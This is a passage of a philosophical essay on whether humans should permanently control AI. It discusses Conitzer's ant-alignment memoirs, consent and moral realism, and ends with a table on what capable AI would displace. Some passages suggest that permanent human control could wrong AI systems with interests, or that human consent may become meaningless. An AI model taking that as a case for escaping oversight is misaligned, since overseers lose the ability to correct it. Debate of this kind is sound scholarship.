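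One could argue that humans should "always" govern because people alive now can't give up self-government on behalf of later generations. This argument would require that later generations be able to undo any transfer of power, which is close to what Burnham wants and still gives humans no supreme status. It would take a much stronger premise to show that humans must stay in charge forever, even if every generation freely preferred otherwise and the machines were wise and had interests of their own. A belief in human superiority might provide that premise, but the case for human control today doesn't require such a belief.

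### Ants in control of humans

It is easy to favour control by the less capable party when we are that party. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, puts us on the other side. He imagines that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, not by our idea of what is good for ants but by the ants' own. He then writes seven short memoirs by humans who live this way, each under a different arrangement:

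| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die of one |
| 2 | Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | Study what they like in their free time, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and go on building bridges |
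| 4 | Give ants information, but never act | They can report where food is, but can't explain infection |
| 5 | Act on their science, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, and may not use an antifungal |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the anthill and its surroundings as they are | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect one species on Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans argues about it, and engineers fly ants close to the speed of light |

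Conitzer takes it for granted that the goal is to serve the ants, and doesn't argue that the humans should be free. He argues that a superintelligent AI would have options we can't think of, so we might be unable to give it sensible instructions.

The memoirs weaken the intuition that the less capable party is always safest in control. Tight control saves the ants from anteater farms, but it also kills them, because the humans know how to stop the fungus and aren't allowed to. Anyone who argues from the risk of error has to count that kind of error too. In Memoir 6, countless people on many planets spend their lives guarding a single species that has no idea they exist, and most readers will feel that this is unfair to the people. Conitzer warns that our sympathy for other humans may mislead us here, since the humans stand for AI. Permanent human control of AI would be open to the same complaint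 if AI systems have interests, but not if they have none.

Unlike ants, humans can understand enough to consent to something without knowing how it works. A patient who knows no chemistry can agree to take an antifungal because she understands that she is ill, that the drug will probably cure her and that the doctor knows things she doesn't. So people could reasonably let an AI system act in ways they don't understand, provided they could judge the results and stop it. They would still have control, though it would be looser than in most of the memoirs.

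It works only as long as the results make sense to us. Conitzer considers that AI may end up only slightly better than the best human experts, so that we could still offer an opinion with effort and help. He doubts this, noting that our intuitive grasp of quantum physics is still poor after a century. The council in Memoir 7 has to guess what ants would want from relativity, and there may be no fact about that. If AI goes that far beyond us, asking for our consent to its plans might be as meaningless as asking the ants for theirs.

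He links this to the question of whether there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence might find them more reliably than we can, and we might feel safer in its hands. But in a footnote he asks whether we would accept the result if it turned out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard. Williams's aliens present the same choice, and we would still have to decide whether to go along even if a machine had perfect moral knowledge. Someone who would refuse wants an AI to answer to humans as well as be good.

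### What more capable AI would displace

Greater capability alone would weaken the case for human distinctiveness less than either side tends to assume. For transcendental humanism, it matters much more whether a machine really reasons or gives things meaning. For minimal humanism, the effect depends on which claims someone has made about human abilities.

| Sense of human primacy | Transcendental humanism | Minimal humanism |
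|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI that outperforms us displaces nothing essential. AI that really reasons displaces the claim that only humans do. | AI displaces each claim that humans do something better, as soon as it does that thing better. Differences in how humans learn and live can remain. |
| Moral rank | Humans keep their rank, but a machine with reason would share it. | There is no rank to displace. Loyalty to humans, if someone adds it, doesn't depend on being the most capable. |
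| Authority | A machine with reason would be an equal with a claim to a say, however much cleverer it was. | AI displaces the argument that humans decide best. Consent and self-determination still support human control of human affairs, and accountability does so until machines can answer for their decisions. |
| Source of meaning | A machine that gave the world order or meaning would end the human monopoly. One that was merely more capable would not. | There is no monopoly to displace. People would still have purposes of their own. |
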